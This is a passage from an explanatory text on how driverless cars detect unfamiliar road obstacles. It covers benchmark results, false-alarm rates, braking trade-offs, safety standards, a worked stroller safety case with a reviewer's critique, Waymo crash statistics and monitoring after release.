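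Another score, the squared Mahalanobis distance, compares the network's features *f* for an input with their mean *μ* and covariance Σ in ordinary data:

$$d^2 = (f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)$$

The covariance describes how the features normally vary together, so an unusual combination gets a high score even if each feature looks normal by itself.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection*, apply this distance to reconstruction errors. One part of their system learns to reconstruct the features of ordinary scenes, so it should reconstruct a sofa in the road badly. The other part, a classifier, learns from known classes and artificial obstacles. When they trained the two parts separately, the classifier missed 678 objects completely, and reconstruction found at least part of 249 of them. The combined system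 can still miss an unfamiliar object whose features resemble those of normal scenes.

A third approach is to look for gaps in the area recognised as road. Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, use SAM 2, a general model for outlining objects, to outline the road. Any patch within it that SAM 2 doesn't confidently recognise as road is a possible obstacle. Manhole covers and lane markings cause false alarms, so the software discards patches at the same estimated depth as the road around them. This step can also discard flat debris. Varghese and colleagues argue that flat objects are usually less dangerous, which is true of a flattened box but not of an oil spill or a board with nails in it.

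Fog can make an entire image unfamiliar even if every object in it is ordinary, so Schmidt and colleagues score the whole image separately from its parts. The distinction is useful because the car can steer around an unfamiliar object but may have to slow down or stop driving in unfamiliar conditions.

### Benchmark results from 2025 and 2026

STU contains 70 recordings with unfamiliar objects, 68 of them staged. Its scoring covers objects within 50 metres that return at least five lidar points. A scan has about 100,000 points, and typically only a few dozen of them belong to unfamiliar objects.

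*DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi et al., 2026) adds night, rain and snow, with 33 recordings containing objects such as ladders and shopping carts. The camera benchmark RoadObstacle has 412 images of obstacles on the road.

The table gives AP per point or pixel instead of per box. FPR95 is the share of familiar points that the system wrongly flags as unfamiliar when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

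| Benchmark | Method | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STU | Three networks combined, 2025 | 6.9 | 37.3% |
| STU | LIDO, 2026 | 27.5 | 34.9% |
| STU | Jiang and colleagues | 90.0 | 0.08% |
| DriveOSS | LIDO, 2026 | 4.4 | 32.7% |
| RoadObstacle | Classifier confidence | 15.7 | 16.6% |
| RoadObstacle | Varghese and colleagues | 51.3 | 3.8% |

Results on STU improved greatly in 18 months, but an FPR95 of 0.08% still means about 80 false points in a scan of 100,000, probably more than the number of points on unfamiliar objects. The results are less favourable when whole objects are counted. Jiang and colleagues' system found 65.7% of object sightings, counting a sighting as found only if the predicted outline overlapped the true one by more than half. It also reported 331 false objects in 1,960 scans. At ten scans a second, that would be about 1.7 false objects per second, although some may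 be real objects with poor outlines. All these results come from 19 recordings made in clear weather during the day.

LIDO was tested on both lidar benchmarks, STU and DriveOSS. Its FPR95 is about the same on both, but its AP is much lower on DriveOSS. DriveOSS does not include the newest methods from STU, so their performance in rain and snow is unknown. Adding cameras to one lidar model improved its recognition of known classes in ordinary scenes but made all five unfamiliarity scores less accurate.

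Camera results also depend heavily on the benchmark. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) lists a best AP of 95.2 on a version of RoadAnomaly with only 60 images. On a larger successor, where objects can appear anywhere in the scene, Varghese and colleagues' road-based method scored only 14.6. Another benchmark, Fishyscapes, left out images in which the anomaly was a bike or a child, according to the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), so good results on it do not show that a system would flag a child it fails to recognise.

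### The cost of false alarms

Most objects on the road are familiar, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 object in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among a million objects:

- unfamiliar objects flagged: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- familiar objects flagged: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999
- false alarms for each true one: 9,999 / 95 ≈ 105

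Yan and colleagues set LIDO's threshold to catch 95% of unfamiliar points in one part of DriveOSS, then applied it to another part. The overlap between the flagged points and the truly unfamiliar ones was 1.07%, so only about one in 90 flagged points was actually unfamiliar.

The car can reduce false alarms by tracking objects over time and responding only to those it flags in three frames in a row. If errors in different frames were independent, the million objects would then produce about one false alarm and 86 true ones. But a manhole cover that looks strange in one frame usually looks strange in the next. If half of the wrongly flagged objects are flagged in every frame, about 5,000 false alarms remain, or 58 for each true one. Waiting for two more frames at ten frames a second also delays the response by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 45 mph travels four metres.

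In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, using up to four earlier scans cut the FPR95 of the reconstruction part from 1.94% to 0.85%. Moving objects are harder to follow. Varghese and colleagues linked detections by how much they overlapped from frame to frame. Their tracking score was slightly below zero, which means errors outnumbered real objects.

Many false alarms also have no effect on the car's path. The car has to avoid an oddly painted van whether or not the system flags it as unfamiliar. Suppose that one in 50 wrongly flagged objects is in or near the car's path, compared with one in five truly unfamiliar ones. That leaves about 200 false alarms and 19 true ones in or near the path, or roughly 11 to 1. False alarms do harm mostly when the car could safely have kept going, as with a manhole cover or a cloud of steam.

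Training on harmless lookalikes can reduce false alarms. *Beyond the Beep* (2026) describes a system that predicts collisions from driving video. After the developers added more of these examples, its false alarm rate fell from 10.9% to 4.6% with no loss of recall. Animals remained its most difficult group.

### Slowing down, stopping and asking for help

A car does not have to choose between ignoring a warning and braking hard. Suppose that hitting an unfamiliar object does 1,000 units of harm. Slowing down and keeping clear costs 0.5 units and prevents 60% of the harm, while a hard stop costs 20 units, mainly because of the risk from behind, and prevents 95%. With these invented figures, the expected harm depends on the probability that the obstacle is real:

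| Probability | Continue | Slow and keep clear | Stop hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.54 | 20.005 |
| 1% | 10 | 4.5 | 20.5 |
| 50% | 500 | 200.5 | 45 |

Slowing down becomes the best choice at a probability of about 0.08%, and stopping hard becomes the best choice at about 5.6%. A warning that is wrong 99 times in 100 can therefore be useful if the first response is mild. Slowing down also gives the sensors more time. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and comfortable braking at 3 m/s², a car needs about 73 metres to stop from 45 mph but only 34 metres from 30 mph.

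If the object still looks solid as the car gets closer, the car can pass it with extra space, provided the next lane is free. Otherwise it has to stop. It can then ask a remote operator whether to wait, go around or turn back. The operator may answer slowly or wrongly, as in the Austin school bus case, so the car has to wait somewhere safe.

Stopping is dangerous on a railway crossing, in the middle of an intersection or in a fast lane. Suppose a car travels at 56 mph with a truck 37.5 metres behind it at the same speed. The truck driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², so the truck needs 100 metres to stop. If the car brakes at 7 m/s², it stops after 45 metres and the truck hits it. If the car brakes at 3 m/s², it needs 104 metres to stop, which gives the truck enough room to stop behind it. The car can brake this gently only if it detects the obstacle early enough.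 If the car detects a small object late, driving over the object may be safer than braking hard or swerving.

A team has to test the system's whole response to an object it cannot name, as well as the detector. In some *Fail2Drive* route pairs, one route has an ordinary obstacle, such as a parked vehicle or construction work, and the other has an obstacle that the tester can build from any objects in the simulator.

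### Whether the car needs a name

Sykora and colleagues argue that the most general requirement is to separate what blocks the car's path from what it can drive over. A car that never hits anything solid would avoid sofas, strollers and objects nobody has thought of, without a list of classes. Using geometry also avoids some of the harm from wrong labels. In Tempe, the sensors had located the pedestrian, but the software repeatedly discarded her earlier positions because her label kept changing.

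Avoiding a collision is only part of driving safely. A child, a bag and a police officer may all be motionless in the road, but each calls for a different response. The child may suddenly run, so the car should slow down early and leave plenty of space. The car can usually drive over an empty plastic bag, and braking hard for one puts the people behind at risk. It has to obey the officer as well as avoid hitting her.

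Tracking an object's motion partly makes up for not knowing what the object is. A bag drifting sideways in the wind moves differently from a child, and TriO forecasts how occupied space will move. But past motion gives little warning that a child standing still is about to run, and the car cannot infer from shape or speed that an officer's raised hand means stop.

Geometry is best used as a minimum safeguard that works even when recognition fails. Identifying the object can then justify a different response, but the system should require stronger evidence before responding less cautiously, because mistaking a child for a bag could be fatal, while the opposite error only delays the car by a few seconds. Without better evidence, the system should treat an unnamed object of about a person's size as if it might be a person and might start to move.

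## Deciding whether the evidence supports release

A detector's recall, the gaps in its test data and the car's response to unnamed objects all affect whether the car is safe enough to release. A safety case combines them into a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, such as carrying passengers on certain city streets at up to 35 mph. The developer divides this main claim into narrower ones, gives evidence for each and writes down the assumptions. A reviewer can then look for steps that fail, which is much harder with separate test reports.

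### What the standards cover

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022), covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the car is broken. The cause may be limited performance, such as a detector that misses distant strollers, or a gap in the specification. ISO (2022) gives the example of a car that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it. A label set without strollers has the same kind of gap.

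The standard divides scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. For strollers, the four groups might contain:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | In tests, the car stops for strollers in daylight | In tests, the detector misses strollers with dark rain covers at night |
| Unknown | Nobody has tested jogging strollers, but the car would stop for them | Nobody has tested child trailers behind bicycles, and the car would miss them |

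Testing and slice discovery can turn an unknown hazard into a known one, but the car becomes safer only when the developer fixes the failure or limits where and how the car drives. ISO 21448 treats the remaining risk from known and unknown hazards separately, so good results on known hazards are not enough to support release.

The ISO standard sets no numerical limit on either risk. Its examples use letters in place of numbers, such as one accident per *X* km or no hazardous behaviour in *Y* hours of driving, and the developer has to choose and justify the values. The standard defines a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", and people can easily disagree about what those concepts rule out.

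ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, adds guidance on machine learning. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) list the dataset properties that ISO/PAS 8800 describes: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Completeness and independence are especially relevant to rare objects. Completeness means much the same as in EASA's guidance for aviation. A dataset lacks independence if frames from one video are in both the training and the test data, or if all the data come from the same streets. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a study of mapping models that found this problem in nuScenes and Argoverse 2, which often include the same places more than once. The models performed significantly worse once the researchers separated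 training and test data by location.

Abbaspour and colleagues also turn the general properties into requirements that a program can check. In their example, a dataset must contain at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. A dataset without a single stroller could meet this requirement, so meeting it proves little about rare objects.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products from the safety organisation UL, requires a safety case and lists the topics it must address. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. Its lists are deliberately incomplete, and the scope published on GlobalSpec describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". A company could therefore work through every list and still overlook strollers.

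These documents are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes the legal position in early 2024. In the US, manufacturers certified their own compliance with federal safety standards and needed no federal approval before release. NHTSA could act afterwards, mainly through recalls of features that posed an unreasonable risk. The EU required type approval, in which independent testers examine a vehicle before a government certifies it. The UK generally required risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. Koopman and Widen knew of no country that required conventional cars to follow even ISO 26262, the older standard on electronic faults, although Germany seemed to encourage it strongly for fully automated ones. Developers will therefore usually have to set the numerical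 limits in a stroller argument themselves.

### A safety argument for strollers

In this example, a driverless taxi operates on city streets at up to 35 mph. All the figures in the argument are invented except the braking distances and the statistics calculated from the test results. The developer will accept at most 0.01 stroller collisions caused by perception failures per million miles, the same rate at which it estimates human drivers hit strollers.

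| Step | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The car may hit a stroller that it detects too late | Fleet logs show 40 strollers in or entering the car's path per million miles |
| Required recall | The car must find 90% of strollers by 46 m and 99% by 25 m | Braking distances at 35 mph |
| Sample size | The detector meets both requirements | Of 299 different strollers, it missed 18 at 46 m and none at 25 m |
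| Slice search | No kind of stroller has much lower recall | Two search methods found one weak slice, dark rain covers, which the developer fixed and retested |
| Coverage | The tests include the conditions in the ODD | At least ten strollers in each of 24 combinations of light, weather and side seen |
| Fallback | The car slows for solid objects it cannot name | It responded to 90% of strollers when engineers deleted the detector's boxes |
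| Residual risk | The collision rate is below 0.01 per million miles | An estimate of 0.008 |

The distances assume a car travelling at 35 mph and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. The car needs 46 metres to stop comfortably, braking at 3 m/s², and 22 metres to stop in an emergency, braking at 7 m/s². The developer added three metres to the emergency distance. The requirement at 46 metres is less strict because a late detection there leads to harder braking, not necessarily a collision. With 18 misses in 299, the miss rate at 46 metres is probably below 9%.

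For the residual risk, the developer assumes that the detector misses 1% of strollers at 25 metres, the fallback fails for 10% of those, and the car also fails to respond to the adult pushing the stroller in 20% of the remaining cases:

$$40 \times 0.01 \times 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.008 \text{ collisions per million miles}$$

The same calculation gives the required recall. To stay below 0.01 collisions per million miles, the detector can miss at most 0.01 / (40 × 0.10 × 0.20) = 1.25% of strollers, which the developer tightened to 1%. The right limit depends on how often the car meets the object and what happens after a miss, so 1% may be far too strict for trash cans and too lenient for other objects. At a 1% miss rate, the expected rate is 0.008 collisions per million miles, so a fleet that drives two million miles a week would still hit a stroller about once every 14 months. The people who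 approve the release should also see the risk expressed as the expected time between collisions.

### How a reviewer would attack it

A reviewer might first ask how the 40 encounters were counted. A count based on the car's own detections excludes every stroller that the car missed. The reviewer would also ask whether "stroller" includes child trailers and unattended strollers. An unattended stroller has no adult with it for the car to detect, so the last factor rises from 20% to 100% and the risk per encounter is five times as high.

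The distances hold only under ideal conditions. If the car takes 0.7 seconds to react, it needs 28 metres to make an emergency stop. On a wet road where it can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 29 metres even with the shorter reaction time. In both cases, detecting the stroller at 25 metres is too late. The test also does not cover a stroller that emerges from behind a parked van ten metres ahead, so the developer needs a separate argument about speed near parked cars.

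The 299 strollers may come from a few neighbourhoods, some of which may be in the training data. The reviewer should also ask how many versions of the detector the developer tested. Suppose the developer tested five versions that each miss 1% of strollers, using 299 new strollers each time. The chance that at least one version passes by detecting all 299 is 23%, compared with 5% for a single test.

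The reviewer can test the slice search by planting a weakness. An engineer deletes the detector's boxes for one kind of stroller, such as double strollers, and asks the search team to look for weak slices without telling them what changed. If the team does not find the planted slice, its failure to find others is little evidence that there are none. This check takes little work, but it can test only for kinds of stroller that are in the data.

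The coverage claim is statistically weak for individual cells, because a detector that finds all ten strollers in a cell could still have a true miss rate of 26% there. The 1% limit can therefore be claimed only for the average over all cells. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is necessary for showing correct behaviour but does not guarantee it.

The fallback evidence is probably the weakest. The developer needs to know how the fallback performs on strollers that the detector misses, but the detector missed none at 25 metres. Deleting its boxes tests the fallback on strollers that were easy to detect. A thin, dark frame that returns few lidar points could defeat the detector and the fallback together, and darkness could also hide the adult. If the fallback fails on half the missed strollers and the car then fails to respond to half the adults, the estimate rises to

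$$40 \times 0.01 \times 0.50 \times 0.50 = 0.1 \text{ collisions per million miles}$$

This is ten times the limit. To compensate, the detector's miss rate would have to be below 0.1%, and showing that requires testing it on 2,995 different strollers without a miss. Measuring the collision rate directly by driving is no easier, because it would take about 300 million miles without a collision to show that the rate is below 0.01 per million miles. The stroller argument also leaves out the harm that stopping can cause, such as a rear-end collision or, as Koopman and Widen point out, a delay to emergency services.

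The reviewer could ask for a lower speed limit instead of rejecting the release outright. At 25 mph, a car needs only 24 metres to stop comfortably, and it can make an emergency stop within 17 metres even with the slower reaction or the wet road. The lower limit would resolve the objections about distance, but not the one about shared failures. To address that objection, the developer could record volunteers with hard-to-see strollers at night and test the detector and fallback on the same recordings.

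### What a fleet's crash record can show

Once a fleet has driven far enough, its crash record is evidence that does not depend on a chain of assumptions about perception. According to Fortune (November 2026), Waymo reported that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the difference as 841 crashes. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and 1,026 for the human drivers.

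Chance alone cannot explain a gap this large, because with 185 crashes the random error is only about two or three percentage points in either direction. The human benchmark is less certain. Koopman and Widen cite a fivefold difference in fatality rates per mile between the safest and most dangerous types of road in Pennsylvania, so a comparison has to match road types carefully. But the benchmark would have to be about 5.5 times too high to erase Waymo's advantage, which seems unlikely because the comparison already tries to match conditions.

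An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a reduction of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data for automated cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Even so, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have reduced the total number of injury crashes. The evidence on deaths is weaker because human driving over the same distance would lead to only about four, at the US average of one death per 74 million miles that Koopman and Widen cite.

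This evidence cannot rule out a blind spot for strollers. At the invented rate of 0.01 per million miles, human drivers would hit about three strollers in 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had hit 12, four times as many, and had 173 other injury crashes, the total would still be 185 and the reduction still 82%. Even if the cars had hit no strollers, we could not conclude with 95% confidence that they were safer than human drivers around strollers.

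Breaking the crash record down by category helps where there are enough crashes. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that Waymo's advantage is larger for pedestrians and cyclists, which is good evidence against a general failure to detect people on foot. *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that Austin was an exception to the IIHS result, so an overall figure can hide differences between cities as well as between objects. Strollers and wheelchairs are too rare to analyze this way.

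An injury record also omits dangerous behaviour that happened to hurt nobody, such as driving past stopped school buses. Because the record combines many software versions, a failure introduced in the latest release would hardly affect it.

### Whether total harm should decide

Some people argue that a car should go into service as soon as it reduces total harm. Koopman and Widen say that a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves popularised one version of this view, that being 10% safer than human drivers is enough. If Waymo's figures are right, its cars prevent about three injury crashes per million miles. Taking a fleet that drives two million miles a week off the road for three months to fix a stroller problem would then lead to about 80 more injury crashes, while the problem itself might have caused one or two. The people in those 80 crashes matter just as much as anyone the stroller problem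 would have hurt, even though nobody could tell which crashes the fleet would have prevented.

Koopman and Widen argue that a net reduction in harm is necessary but not sufficient. They imagine a technology that halves road deaths, but all the remaining victims are children getting on or off school buses. They also cite a researcher's example of cars that kill 1,000 fewer occupants and 100 more pedestrians. These cars save 900 lives overall but transfer risk to pedestrians, who may gain nothing from them. A 2020 European Commission report on ethics recommends that no category of road user face a higher risk, even if total harm falls. Courts judge fault case by case, so a driver who has saved many lives is still liable for negligently killing someone.

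Group limits have the same multiple comparisons problem as slice discovery, because some groups will look worse by chance. A developer therefore has to name the groups before looking at the results, and the hazard list is the natural place to do it.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the developer can reduce the risk to one group without withdrawing the whole fleet. For example, a lower speed limit on streets where strollers are common preserves most of the benefit. When such a restriction is available, it is hard to justify exposing a known group to a foreseeable failure. The views conflict only when the failure cannot be fixed soon and any effective restriction would take most of the cars off the road. A sensible rule for ordinary cases is to require lower total harm than comparable human driving and, for each group on the hazard list, a risk no higher than human drivers pose to it.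 Where crashes are too rare to measure that risk, the developer has to rely on an argument like the one for strollers.

Waymo's published release process uses both kinds of evidence. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria, including predicted collision rates, compliance with traffic rules and behaviour around vulnerable road users, but gives no numerical targets. The vulnerable road user category covers pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, so a reviewer would want to know whether Waymo assesses wheelchair users separately. Another criterion assesses scenarios with a high potential for injury, including how quickly new ones turn up. It prioritises scenarios that occur more often than an unpublished threshold, which could leave out rare objects.

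No criterion automatically overrides the others, although Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked releases. The people who write Waymo's safety case are independent of those who run the tests, which should make them more willing to look for faults. The company's safety board decides whether and how to release the software. It can limit the ODD, cap the fleet's mileage, distribute the miles across cities or introduce the software in stages. Each of these reduces the number of people exposed if the safety case is wrong.

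### Monitoring after release

Abbaspour and colleagues list several signs that a detector is receiving data unlike its training data: changes in the network's features, changes in its confidence and alerts from a system that flags unfamiliar inputs. Averaging these signals over all objects can hide a failure on strollers, as average recall can. Objects the detector misses also have no confidence score to monitor.

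Late detections are more revealing. If the car first detects a stroller at 12 metres, software can trace it backwards through the recording and check whether it was visible at 46 metres. A larger model, too slow to run in the car, can search the recordings overnight for strollers that the car's detector missed. Because both models may share a blind spot, people also need to check a random sample of the raw recordings. Labels that keep changing, sudden braking near the same kind of object and complaints from the public are also useful leads. The hazard list can go out of date too, and the scope of UL 4600, as listed on GlobalSpec, explicitly includes changes in object types over a product's life.

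The developer should decide before release how many misses a week will trigger action. On the invented figures, a fleet driving two million miles a week encounters 80 strollers in or near its path. With a 1% miss rate at 25 metres, the fleet would average 0.8 misses a week and have four or more in only about one week in 110. If the miss rate rose to 5%, it would have four or more in 57% of weeks, so an alarm set at four would probably go off within two weeks. The alarm works only if the overnight check finds most of the misses.

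After some events, the developer should restrict operation without waiting for statistics. Every car in the fleet runs the same software, so a failure in one car can recur in others under the same conditions. If a car fails to respond to a stroller in its path and nobody yet knows why, the developer should restrict the ODD immediately. It can lower the speed, avoid certain streets or stop driving at night, depending on the conditions in which the failure occurred. If it cannot identify those conditions, it may have to suspend the service. Favarò and colleagues list partial and complete suspension as possible responses to problems in the field.

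Before lifting the restriction, the developer has to show that the fix works. The old software should fail on the original recording and the new software should pass. Otherwise, the developer may have fixed the wrong fault. The new version then has to pass the same tests as any other repaired model, on new strollers and on similar objects. A 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 covers retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment together, which makes sense because a retrained detector can fail in new ways.

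The last check is on the road, and it can take months. If a failure occurred once in two million miles before the fix, the fleet has to drive six million miles without another to show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen. Showing a tenfold reduction takes 60 million failure-free miles, or 30 weeks at two million miles a week. These figures assume that failures occur independently. If they cluster, a period without failures is weaker evidence of improvement. After Waymo's June 2026 update for closed freeway lanes, for example, three months passed before the incidents resumed. The developer should therefore count both the miles driven since the fix and the relevant situations encountered, such as lane closures or strollers at night.
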